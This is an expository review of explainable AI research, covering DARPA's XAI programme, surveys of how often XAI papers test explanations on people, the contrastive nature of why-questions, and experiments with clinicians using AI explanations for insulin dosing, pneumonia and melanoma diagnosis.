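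The finding about difficulty is less certain. Working outside the programme, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that explanations based on input features reduced overreliance, the habit of accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong, for easy decisions but not for difficult ones. This does not directly contradict Turek's finding, which concerns how well people performed. Both results would also make sense if some tasks were difficult because they are tedious to do by hand and others because the user lacks the knowledge to judge the answer. Explanations could help a lot with the first kind, but a user who cannot judge the answer may be unable to judge the explanation either. Anyone designing an interface for credit officers would need to know which kind of difficulty the officers face.

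Turek adds that the measures can change over time, which is a particular problem for trust. A user may trust a system after an hour's session but stop trusting it after a month of its mistakes, or the reverse. The only report he cites for the user studies dates from May 2019 and covers the first phase, in which developers chose their own test problems and ran the experiments on their own systems. Some of his conclusions may therefore rest on developers' evaluations of their own work.

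### Birds, X-rays and poisoned networks

The experiment with the most complete numbers in Turek's briefing measured a network's accuracy, not people's understanding. It used Guided Zoom, a technique from the team led by the University of California, Berkeley, that corrects an image network with an explanation algorithm. The network predicts what a picture shows. The algorithm then finds the evidence in the picture behind that prediction, and the system compares it with the evidence for the same class in the training pictures. If the two match badly, the system can change its answer. The researchers tested the technique on classes that differ only in small details, such as variants of the same aircraft, using a standard network called ResNet-101.

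| Pictures | Accuracy of the ordinary network | Accuracy with Guided Zoom | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 11% |

The gains are modest but useful, and they require no effort from the user. They are weaker evidence that the explanations were faithful, because a closer look at the bird's head might improve the answer even if the network had originally relied on the branch.

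Radiologists took part in another experiment, by researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare. The network looked for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and explained its decision by showing examples of what it had learned. The Rutgers team chose the examples by Bayesian teaching, a theory of how a teacher should pick examples for a learner. In its usual form:

P(D | θ) ∝ P_L(θ | D) · P(D)

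Here θ is what the user should learn about the network, D is a set of examples, and P_L(θ | D) is the probability that a learner who sees D will arrive at θ. P(D) is the probability of choosing D before considering what it teaches. The method favours examples that would lead the user to the right conclusion.

Suppose the network has learned to react to the tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, and not to the collapsed lung. A radiologist thinks it equally likely that the network reacts to the tube or to the lung. If the network labels an X-ray with both a tube and a collapsed lung as positive, this doesn't help her decide, because both explanations predict that answer. An X-ray with a tube and a healthy lung that the network also labels positive is more useful. If the tube explanation gives this answer a probability of 0.9 and the lung explanation 0.1, her belief in the tube explanation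 rises from 50% to 90%. Bayesian teaching would therefore show her the X-ray with the healthy lung.

Finding the best examples can require a lot of computing. There are more than 41 billion ways to choose four pictures from 1,000, so a system with a realistic training set has to search selectively.

The radiologists could predict the network's answers better than they could tell whether a patient had the condition. This suggests that they understood the network, which could help them overrule it when it is wrong, but it does not show that they diagnosed patients more accurately. Turek also gives no scores and no comparison with radiologists who saw no examples, so it is unclear how much the examples contributed.

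A project at Carnegie Mellon University had a more practical result. An attacker can poison an image network by planting a trigger, such as a coloured patch, in its training pictures, so that the network gives a wrong answer whenever the trigger appears. The researchers built a tool that lets a person generate altered pictures, look for possible triggers in them and test each one. As of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than the automated detectors alone. The team also found that an attack can work without the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned network. The explanation led to an action, but the user was an expert looking for faults, much like the bank's model developer.

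### Hoffman's analysis of 34 systems

Robert Hoffman of IHMC and his colleagues later asked how much XAI systems in general were helping their users. They used a scorecard from *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (2021), which Klein, Hoffman and Mueller had written for the DARPA programme. In *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues complain that many systems offer only clues or hints about the model.

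As Afroogh and colleagues summarise the study, Hoffman's group started with 165 articles and kept 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021. They included a system only if a machine had actually generated its explanations. They then sorted the explanations into seven categories, here illustrated with what the bank could offer a credit officer:

| Category | Example from the bank |
|---|---|
| Basic surface features | The facts that counted most in this refusal |
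| Success instances | Earlier applicants whom the network judged correctly |
| Failure instances | Earlier applicants whom it misjudged |
| AI reasoning | How the network combined income and debts into a score |
| Diagnosis of failures | Why it tends to misjudge self-employed people |
| Exploration | A screen on which the officer can change the application and watch the score |
| Interactive adaptation | A system that adjusts as the officer questions and corrects it |

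Most systems either fell into the lower categories, which give the user little support, or did not let the user interact with them at all. Interactive adaptation, which Hoffman's group considers the most helpful, was the rarest. LIME's list of weighted words would probably count as basic surface features.

The study shows what kinds of explanation researchers were publishing, but not how much users understood. Turek's finding about mental effort suggests that a credit officer in a hurry may do better with three correct facts than with a system that invites questions. Hoffman and his colleagues also had a stake in the result, since they had spent years telling developers to pay more attention to psychology. Still, systems that merely list input features are easy to recognise, so a different group would probably not have found mostly interactive ones.

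These systems appeared during the programme's last years, yet the typical one still did little to help users work out how the model behaved. Some DARPA-funded teams had aimed to do more. Researchers at Oregon State University designed an interface for browsing thousands of a game-playing system's decisions, and the University of Texas at Dallas planned one in which users could correct the model. Cooperation seems to have influenced DARPA-funded designs more than others.

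### What the programme left behind

Afroogh and colleagues blame the programme for pushing post-hoc explanation into the mainstream and making interpretable models an afterthought. They write that DARPA funded post-hoc techniques such as LIME and Grad-CAM, but preprints of both appeared before the programme's research began. LIME's appeared in February 2016, six months before DARPA's call and 15 months before the research started. The preprint for Grad-CAM, which marks the parts of an image that contributed most to a network's answer, followed in October 2016. Raytheon BBN's team did use Grad-CAM in the programme, but that does not mean DARPA funded its development.

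The name of the field predates DARPA's programme. Martens and colleagues note that people generally attribute the term XAI to the agency's project, but the reference list in DARPA's call includes a 2006 paper called "Building explainable artificial intelligence systems".

The broader criticism is harder to assess. On paper, the programme had a balanced portfolio. The call included three strategies: building interpretable models, modifying neural networks so that they explain themselves, and treating a model as a black box, as LIME does. At least four of the 11 developer teams, led by Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, UCLA and the University of Texas at Dallas, set out to build models that people could understand directly.

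But DARPA also told researchers that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph that shows deep learning as the best-performing and least explainable technique, and decision trees as the reverse. They call the graph notional, meaning that its points are not measurements, and Turek was still showing a notional version in 2021. Anyone who took it for data would conclude that interpretable models are less accurate and would look for a post-hoc method instead. The graph may have done more than the programme's grants to encourage post-hoc explanation, though nobody has measured the effect of either.

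The programme's most tangible products are software and measurement scales. DARPA required the teams to deliver their source code and wanted future developers to have a choice of methods, according to its programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The toolkit site XAITK grew out of this work. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues found that people often choose an explanation method for its convenience, so a good toolkit will spread whatever methods it contains, including those that nobody has shown to help users.

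Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) addressed that problem more directly with scales based on earlier research and their own tests of questionnaires, described in enough detail for other researchers to use. A team can now measure satisfaction with an explanation without inventing its own questions. But for assessing a user's mental model, and how well a person and a system work together, the researchers offer a choice of methods and discuss each one's strengths and weaknesses. Two teams that choose different methods will still have trouble comparing their results.

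## How often explanations draw on social science or are tested on people

DARPA required its teams to work with psychologists and test their systems on people. Most XAI researchers have no funder that requires either. Several groups have counted how many XAI papers include user studies, and their results range from under 1% to more than 20%. Fewer groups have examined whether XAI researchers use what philosophers and psychologists already know about explanation.

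*Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) examined how often explanations draw on social science and how often they are tested on people. Its title comes from a book by Alan Cooper about programmers who design software to suit themselves, and Miller, Howe and Sonenberg feared that AI researchers were building explanations to suit themselves too.

### What people want when they ask why

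Perhaps the most important result from social science, according to Miller and colleagues, is that why-questions are contrastive. Someone who asks "Why P?" usually means "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the person expected instead. In their example, Mr Jones opened a window because he was hot. That explains why he didn't leave it shut, but not why he opened it rather than turn on the air conditioning, since he would have been hot either way.

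People also rarely want every cause of an event, so the speaker picks one or two and the listener fills in the rest. Psychologists have found that people tend to pick causes that are close to the event, unusual or under somebody's control. Finally, people treat an explanation as part of a conversation and expect the speaker to say only what she believes, no more than necessary and nothing irrelevant.

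Feature attribution does little of this. Suppose the bank runs such a method on the refused application and gets the following result, with invented numbers and a cut-off of 0.60:

| Item | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Average applicant (starting point) | 0.68 |
| Income | −0.09 |
| Existing debts | −0.06 |
| Amount requested | −0.02 |
| Repayment record | +0.05 |
| Years in current job | +0.02 |
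| Her score | 0.58 |

The applicant is probably asking "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" A contrastive answer would be "Your income was $200 too low for this loan," which mentions only one of the five input features.

Suppose her sister applied for the same loan with the same income, job history and repayment record but less debt, and was approved. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her and approved her sister, the answer is that her sister owes less. A bank that always reported the feature with the largest effect in the table would wrongly cite income, which is the same for both.

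The table doesn't contain either answer. The bank has to know which question she is asking, and then either run the network again with a higher income or compare the two applications. Miller and colleagues concede that the foil may be hard to identify. But they also see an advantage, because answering a contrastive question requires understanding only the difference between two cases, not every cause of the outcome.

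Many researchers treat contrastive and counterfactual explanations as the same thing. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Ma (2024) says a contrastive explanation answers "why not" and a counterfactual answers "how to be that". The two often coincide, as in the example of the missing $200. They differ in the example of the sister, because the applicant wants to know what distinguished the two applications, not how to change hers.

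Miller and colleagues report that people judge an explanation more by its usefulness and relevance than by how likely the cited cause is to be true, and that they prefer simple explanations even to more probable ones. The bank's false letter about "employment stability" would do well by those standards. A designer who followed these preferences without checking faithfulness could make false explanations more convincing.

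### The reading list of 2017

To see how much of this research had reached XAI, Miller and colleagues examined the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI, which the organisers had compiled from suggestions by people in the field. They left out one of the 23 entries because it was a psychologist's survey of explanation research, and judged 17 of the other 22 papers to be on topic.

They scored each paper separately on its use of social science and on its validation. A paper got a 1 for social science if it cited research, based on experiments with people, on how they explain things, and a 2 if it also derived an explanation algorithm from such research. It got a 1 for validation if its own evaluation used data from behavioural studies.

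They write that four on-topic papers cited relevant social science and that only one built on it, but their table and appendix list five such papers, four scored 1 and one scored 2. Four on-topic papers, including the LIME paper, tested explanations on people. Excluding three others that were reviews or position papers with nothing to test, that is four out of 14, or 29%.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) write in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that none of the 23 papers included any empirical testing, but Miller and colleagues' appendix shows that at least one did. The mistake is understandable, because Miller and colleagues concluded that researchers were not undertaking "serious" behavioural experiments.

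In the appendix, none of the four papers that tested explanations on people was among the five that used social science. Miller and colleagues do not discuss this pattern, and with so few papers it could easily be chance. But it is a reason to treat using social science and testing on people as separate practices, because a researcher can run a user study without having read any psychology.

### Three larger counts

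*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2023) reviews how researchers evaluate explanations. One paper in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. For a loan model, these might be two or three refusals for which the method gave a sensible-looking reason. One paper in five included a user study. The remaining papers, nearly half, must have used some automatic measure without testing the explanations on people.

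Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory ran a much broader search. Over three months, they worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of publications and preprints, and found 18,254 papers from the past decade with keywords for explainable AI in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also had words for testing on people, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people scored each of the 253 and discarded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 109 had not tested their method on people and 128 had, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254. In some of the 109, the researchers argued that their model was explainable by design and needed no test. In others, they had compared its output with labels that people had written, without showing anybody an explanation.

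Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each of their 617 papers claimed. The papers came from three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The main contribution was a new method in 77% of the papers, and 11% gave a formal definition of what explainability requires. User studies were reported in 11%, compared with 56% for tests of faithfulness.

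| Count | Papers | What counted as a test on people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues, 2017 | 17 on-topic papers from a reading list | Evaluation with data from behavioural studies | 4 papers (24%) |
| Nauta and colleagues, 2023 | 361 that introduce, apply or evaluate an XAI method | A user study | About 20% |
| Suh and colleagues, 2025 | 18,254 that match XAI keywords | A human experiment, if the title or abstract also had certain words for testing | 128 papers (0.7%) |
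| Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2026 | 617 from three machine-learning conferences | A user study, according to a language model | 11% |

### Why the shares differ so much

The 0.7% figure is so low mainly because of how Suh and colleagues searched. To be among the 253, a paper needed "human", "user" or a similar word almost directly before one of seven terms: experiment, test, trial, evaluate, validate, feedback or interview. "Study" is not on the list, so an abstract that reports "a user study with 40 loan officers" would not qualify, although "user study" is probably the most common name for a test on people. The search would also miss abstracts that mention only "participants" and papers that describe their experiments only in the main text.

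Nobody read the other 18,001 papers, so the count of 128 is a minimum, and the title's "fewer than 1%" does not follow from it. If about one in ten of the unread papers included a user study, the true share would be about 11%, the same as in the machine-learning conferences. Reading a random sample of 200 unread papers would largely settle whether the share is below 1%.

Other reviews suggest that Suh and colleagues' search missed many papers that tested explanations on people. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, used search terms including "user study" and "participant" and found 97 papers with user studies in five years of nine conferences on AI and human-computer interaction. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers, only 26 of them from conference proceedings, so the two collections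 cannot overlap much. Together they almost certainly contain more human-tested papers than Suh and colleagues found in the whole of Scopus.

The denominator is also too broad. The 18,254 papers would include one on crop yields that mentions explainable AI in its abstract because the researchers ran a feature attribution method, even if they claimed nothing about human understanding. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a narrower set would be better, and argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. That is a fair defence of their general complaint, but 7% is much closer to what other researchers found than to 0.7%.

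The 11% from Moshkovitz and colleagues has a different weakness, which is that they checked very few of the language model's answers. They compared 25 randomly chosen answers with their own and agreed with the model on 22 (88%). The model gave over 12,000 answers to 20 questions, so they checked about one answer per question on average. If 12% of the answers about user studies were wrong, those errors alone could produce a share of 11%. The real error rate for this question is probably lower, since a user study is easy to spot in a paper. The share also varied little between conferences, from 8.6% to 11.4%, although a model that made the same mistake everywhere would produce stable figures too.

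Several things could explain why Nauta and colleagues found nearly twice that share. Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where they say user studies are more common. When they applied the same questions to papers from two other conferences, the shares were 19.2% at CVPR, which covers computer vision, and 19.6% at ACL, which covers language processing. Those figures are based on few papers (the percentages are consistent with 5 out of 26 and 11 out of 56). The field may also have changed. About 19% of the 617 papers were mainly about the internal computations of neural networks, and researchers often do that work for other researchers.

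The share for papers at AI conferences is therefore most likely between one in ten and one in five. No one has a good estimate for the wider literature.

A user study can also be too weak to provide much evidence. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many recruited college students to judge explanations intended for doctors, pilots or security specialists. Some only asked people whether they found the method explainable, yes or no. Rong and colleagues show why that question is inadequate. In the studies they reviewed, explanations tended to make people feel that they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on their understanding when researchers tested it, for instance by asking them to predict the model's next output.

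### What XAI researchers cite

Citations are a rough guide to whether researchers use another discipline's work. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, collected 5,199 papers and sorted them by field using labels from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research. Some of his results show growing contact between disciplines. The share of papers whose authors usually publish in different fields has increased, as have citations between fields. XAI papers in computer science cite XAI papers in psychology more often than the reverse, so some psychological work does reach computer scientists. In medicine, however, XAI papers cite those in computer science more often than computer science papers cite them.

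Growth in cross-field teams does not necessarily mean more use of social science, because a computer scientist and a mathematician who write a paper together also count as a cross-field team. Mathematics is the field outside their own that computer scientists in XAI cite most.

Jacovi also looked at which philosophical works these computer scientists cite, and found that ten works account for 32% of their citations to philosophy. The most cited, with 6.4%, is Peter Lipton's "Contrastive Explanation", which Miller and colleagues draw on. But three of the next four are books on causality that statisticians and computer scientists would also read as part of their own subject. The other, with 3.5%, is "Studies in the Logic of Explanation", a 1948 paper in which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim treat an explanation as a logical deduction from general laws. Miller and colleagues name that theory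 as one of two that XAI researchers should stop building on, because later work found it inconsistent and replaced it. Some of those who cite it may be making the same point.

The labels are unreliable. The ten papers labeled psychology that computer scientists cite most include two that are actually technical papers on attribution, one of which is "A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks". Computer scientists therefore probably draw on psychology less than the citation counts suggest.

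Even researchers who run user studies don't seem to use much psychology. Rong and colleagues examined the references of the 97 papers in their sample and found that most of the frequently cited ones concerned recommender systems, the GDPR or explanation algorithms such as LIME. Only a few concerned cognition. The 2017 reading list, a much smaller sample, showed the same split.

### Why cooperation is rare

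The best-documented reason explanations aren't tested on people more often is the effort of recruiting participants, which automatic measures of faithfulness don't require. In the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, an experiment in which each person saw only one version of the system usually had at least 30 participants, and one with five versions had 1,250. Domain experts are much harder to recruit. One study recruited 14 medical professionals and another recruited five radiologists.

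Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes how much work went into a fairly simple survey that Zofia Frackowiak carried out for her master's thesis. She compared three methods that highlight the parts of a picture behind a network's answer. A pilot led her to use ten familiar animals, because participants could recognise them and judge features such as a trunk or stripes. The methods' different ways of displaying results also confused people in the pilot, so she converted all the results to one format. She collected 148 completed surveys, and participants clearly preferred a method called ProtoPNet. The survey measured which explanations people preferred, not whether the explanations helped them understand the network.

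There is less evidence about speed. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slower and more expensive, but they call this anecdotal. A pilot followed by a redesign takes time, but whether researchers would run more user studies with longer deadlines is a guess.

Researchers do not need a user study to publish at these conferences, since about 89% of the accepted papers in the conference count had none. Because 77% proposed a new method and only 11% included a user study, at least 66% must have proposed a new method without one. These figures do not show whether reviewers prefer such papers, which would require comparing accepted papers with rejected ones. Still, Suh and colleagues want reviewers to start challenging untested claims, and Moshkovitz and colleagues want them to start treating the design of a good evaluation as a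 contribution in its own right.

Reminding researchers of the problem may not be enough. Only 11 of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues selected cited the 2017 article by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg. Six of those 11 had tested their method on people, about the same proportion as among the other papers.

Researchers in different disciplines also publish in different places. Of the 82 healthcare papers with user-centred evaluations, 44 appeared in computer science outlets, 31 in interdisciplinary ones and seven in healthcare journals. A physician who reads only medical journals would miss more than nine in ten of them. Computer scientists can also overlook work outside their field. *Explaining Explanations*, a 2018 survey of machine-learning research, compares itself with an earlier network analysis of 289 core papers and 12,412 papers that cited them. That analysis had found strands of research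 in psychology and social science that the survey had not identified as related.

Separate outlets probably result from the separation between disciplines as much as they cause it. A psychologist whose department judges her by psychology journals gains little from a paper at a machine-learning conference, and a shared journal alone would not change that.

### Whether every paper needs a user study

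Miller and colleagues accept tests without people, especially for methods in early development, and they consider computational problems worth studying for their own sake. Suh and colleagues make an exception to testing on people for research that uses explanations for scientific discovery, because specialists can check the discovery directly. They believe such cases are a small minority.

For other work, they compare XAI with medicine. A drug company would not sell a new drug without clinical trials, however promising it looked in simulations and in mice. They reject the objection that test participants are biased or unrepresentative, because the data sets used to measure accuracy have the same flaws and researchers still measure accuracy. Their argument is persuasive for explanations that people are about to use. But drug companies discard most candidate compounds before any patient takes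 them, so the comparison supports testing in stages rather than a trial for every paper.

The right test also depends on the claim. A user study is a poor way to check whether an explanation is faithful, because that is a question about the model. But if the bank claims that its letters help applicants decide what to do next, it has to find out what applicants do after reading them.

Not every paper needs its own user study if someone else has already tested the method. One careful experiment with LIME could serve many banks that use it for the same purpose. This defence works less well for papers at machine-learning conferences, because most of them propose something new that nobody else can have tested yet. It is weaker still when researchers claim a benefit for users. Stefanowski cites a review in which 97% of the works contained the claim that explanations serve users, although most of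 them included no user study.

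## Explaining predictions to clinicians

Clinicians are among the people XAI is supposed to help, and they can tell when an explanation makes no medical sense. Interviews and experiments with them are therefore a good way to learn what domain experts add to the field and how much effort it takes to involve them.

### Bar charts, heatmaps and what clinicians ask for

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype warning system. It uses seven blood values to estimate the risk that a patient's heart failure is about to get suddenly worse. All 15 saw the same prediction with three explanations:

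- a bar chart from SHAP, a common feature attribution method, showing how far each blood value had pushed the risk up or down
- a table of counterfactuals, listing changed blood values that would lower the risk
- a short rule from a method called Anchors, naming two blood values that were enough to put the patient in the high-risk band

Twelve of the 15 clinicians ranked the bar chart first, and many liked how quickly they could read it. But seven were unsure what some of it meant, and a cardiologist with 25 years' experience did not know what a SHAP value was. Clinicians also asked for normal ranges and trends, which the chart didn't show. They wanted trends because a steep rise in a blood value can matter more than its level. One said that a risk of 83% meant little unless they knew how much it had increased.

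A SHAP bar shows how much a patient's creatinine moved the model's estimate, but not whether the creatinine is normal or rising. Developers could easily add normal ranges. The missing trend was a limitation of the model, which was trained on single laboratory results without earlier ones, so no explanation method could have added it.

Six people misread the counterfactuals as successive measurements of one patient. Others worried about how colleagues might use them. One cardiologist feared that the table, which showed a lower risk at a higher haemoglobin level, might prompt somebody to give an unnecessary transfusion. The table described the model correctly but would have been bad treatment advice. Ten of the 15 found the rule too simple or already knew the information in it.

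After a short introduction, the clinicians gave their opinions on one example of each type of explanation. These opinions show what clinicians want, but not whether it would improve their decisions.

Heatmaps show where in a scan the network found its evidence but not what it found there. In *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders*, Hafeez, Memon and colleagues (2025) collected the opinions of seven medical experts and concluded that doctors may need explanations more like a professor's. In *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics*, Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues (2025) criticize most methods for naming the features behind a decision without any medical reasoning to connect them.

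Some of that reasoning isn't in the model. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. Feature attribution could have correctly shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The risk was lower because hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of its most vulnerable patients. Only someone who knows how hospitals treat patients with asthma would see the problem.

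### Insulin doses, with good and faulty explanations

He, Ying and colleagues (2026) involved doctors much more closely in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Their neural network recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its explanations list the facts and pairs of facts that raised or lowered the recommended dose.

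Three medical experts reviewed early versions of these explanations, and engineers turned their objections into rules. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had gone down from 6 units to 3, and blood sugar after lunch had then risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The explanation counted this combination as a reason to lower the next dose. The experts considered that wrong, and with the new rule the explanation counted it as a reason to raise the dose. In simplified form, the method looks for the explanation α that minimises

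misfit between α and the network + Σₖ λₖ · (violation of medical rule k by α)

A larger λₖ makes the method enforce rule k more strictly. In a blind comparison on 40 cases, endocrinologists judged 74.3% of items fully correct, up from 52.5%.

But this measures how plausible the explanations are, not how faithful they are to the network. If the network had lowered the dose for a bad reason, the original explanation revealed a fault in the network and the rule hid it. The researchers did check that earlier insulin doses, which featured prominently in the explanations, also mattered to the network, but that is a much coarser test than checking each item.

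They then asked eight clinicians, half of them junior and half more senior, to choose doses for 40 patients. Each clinician did this first without AI, then with the AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. The dose recommended by a panel of three specialists counted as correct.

| Support | Average error | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
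| No AI | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

The improvement from no AI to AI with explanations was statistically significant (P < 0.01), but the improvement from no AI to the AI dose alone was not. The dose alone reduced the error by 0.13 units, and adding explanations reduced it by another 0.12, which was not significant either. These figures don't support the suggestion by He and colleagues that doctors may be unwilling to use a black box and that explanations may sometimes be indispensable. Every clinician also saw the same patients and went through the conditions in the same order, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. Accuracy improved significantly only among the junior clinicians, while the senior ones mainly became more confident.

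For ten cases, the researchers kept the AI's dose but replaced its explanation with nonsense by shuffling the listed facts and their effects. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to be plausible, and the researchers did not tell the clinicians about the change. AI support became less helpful and sometimes harmful, especially for junior doctors.

The "benefit" score combines accuracy with confidence and is reported without an uncertainty interval, so it is unclear how much accuracy fell. A clinician who noticed that an explanation was nonsense and sensibly became less confident could also have lowered the score. The experiment gives reason to be wary of bad explanations, but ten cases are too few to estimate the harm.

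### Truthful explanations of a biased model

An earlier experiment tested the opposite failure, in which the explanation is informative but the AI's advice is bad. Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

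Each participant was to judge two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 participants to see only the predictions and 226 to also see explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0% (95% confidence interval 68.3% to 77.8%).

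| Support | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model and explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model and explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, explanations recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even at the top of that interval, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than with no AI.

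The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations explicitly showed the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A developer would probably have recognised this as a fault, but most clinicians have little practice in reading heatmaps and may not see a highlighted bone on an X-ray as a warning. Jabbour said that better explanations would require a lot of discussion between experts from different disciplines.

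### Dermatologists and the later reviews

The most favourable later experiment is *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025). Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 pictures twice, first with only an AI's prediction and later with an explanation as well. Half the pictures showed melanomas and half showed harmless moles. The AI had learned from dermatologists' annotations, so it could name a visual feature that dermatologists use and mark it on the picture.

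Average accuracy rose from 79.9% (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 82.6%) to 82.7% (80.3% to 85.0%). The gain of 2.8 percentage points was statistically significant, but it amounts to about one more picture classified correctly for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Since the explanations always came in the later round, memory and practice may also have contributed to the gain.

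Two reviews from 2026 look at the evidence more broadly, although they count studies instead of estimating an average effect. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* They classify 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured clinicians' decisions as showing a positive effect. At least one of these classifications is generous. In that study, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The 0.8 points added by the explanation were not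 statistically significant.

One study in the same review added an AI that explained its predictions with heatmaps to the live work of an emergency department. The model was accurate, but the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses.

### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ less than their conclusions. Explanations added 1.5 points with Jabbour's standard model, 2.3 with the biased one and 2.8 in Chanda and colleagues' melanoma study. All three could reflect a similar small benefit. Chanda and colleagues compared each dermatologist's results with and without explanations, which makes a small difference easier to detect than comparing two separate groups.

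The tasks also differed. Telling a melanoma from a mole in a single picture is a narrow task, and an explanation can point to the feature that distinguishes them. Respiratory failure can have several causes at once, and much of the evidence is outside the X-ray, which is all the heatmap covers.

The form of the explanation probably also matters. In an earlier study by Chanda and colleagues, explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. That study showed every explanation the AI produced, including low-confidence ones, while the later study showed only those with the highest confidence. The later study also used a better classifier and placed fewer demands on participants, so the shorter explanations may not fully account for the better result. But Ud Din and colleagues reviewed a study in which 28 clinicians became less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer as explanations grew more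 detailed.

Neither the insulin nor the melanoma experiment isolates the contribution of the clinicians who helped to design the explanations. To measure it, researchers would have to give one group of doctors ordinary heatmaps and another group the explanations those clinicians helped to design, using the same AI for both. He and colleagues compared explanations from before and after the experts' corrections, using statistics and endocrinologists' ratings, but did not test whether the corrections led doctors to choose better doses.

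The effect of an explanation may depend most on whether the AI is right. A convincing explanation will probably lead a doctor to follow correct advice and do well, but it does harm when the advice is wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) calls this the "white box paradox". Only six of the 51 imaging studies in the 2026 review explicitly tested for it or for related risks, and two of those found that explanations made decisions safer. In one of the others, clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time in cases that researchers had chosen because the AI was wrong.

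### What it costs to involve clinicians

Asking clinicians for their opinion takes fairly little of their time. The 15 German interviews lasted 27 to 43 minutes each, or between 7 and 11 hours in total. Experiments take far more. The main insulin experiment required 960 dosing decisions and the melanoma study over 2,400 diagnoses, not counting the work of the experts who set the reference doses or reviewed explanations. The only compensation Chanda and colleagues offered was credit as a collaborator, which may appeal more to academic dermatologists than to busy doctors in private practice.

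Expert time is also scarce when developers train the model. Dermatologists had to annotate pictures before an AI could learn to explain melanomas in their terms. The earlier melanoma classifier learned only from annotated pictures, and it had too few to diagnose new cases well. Chanda and colleagues had to redesign it to learn from unannotated pictures too.

Most studies therefore involve few clinicians. The 51 imaging studies had a median of ten participants, and about two thirds had ten or fewer. The largest had 118, but they were not experts. Many decisions depend on even smaller groups. Two cardiologists checked the explanations for the German interviews, and panels of three judged those in the insulin study. If three out of three specialists approve of an explanation, the 95% confidence interval for approval among all such specialists runs from 29% to 100%, even if the three were chosen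 at random. Small panels can catch obvious medical errors but are not enough to establish what the profession needs.

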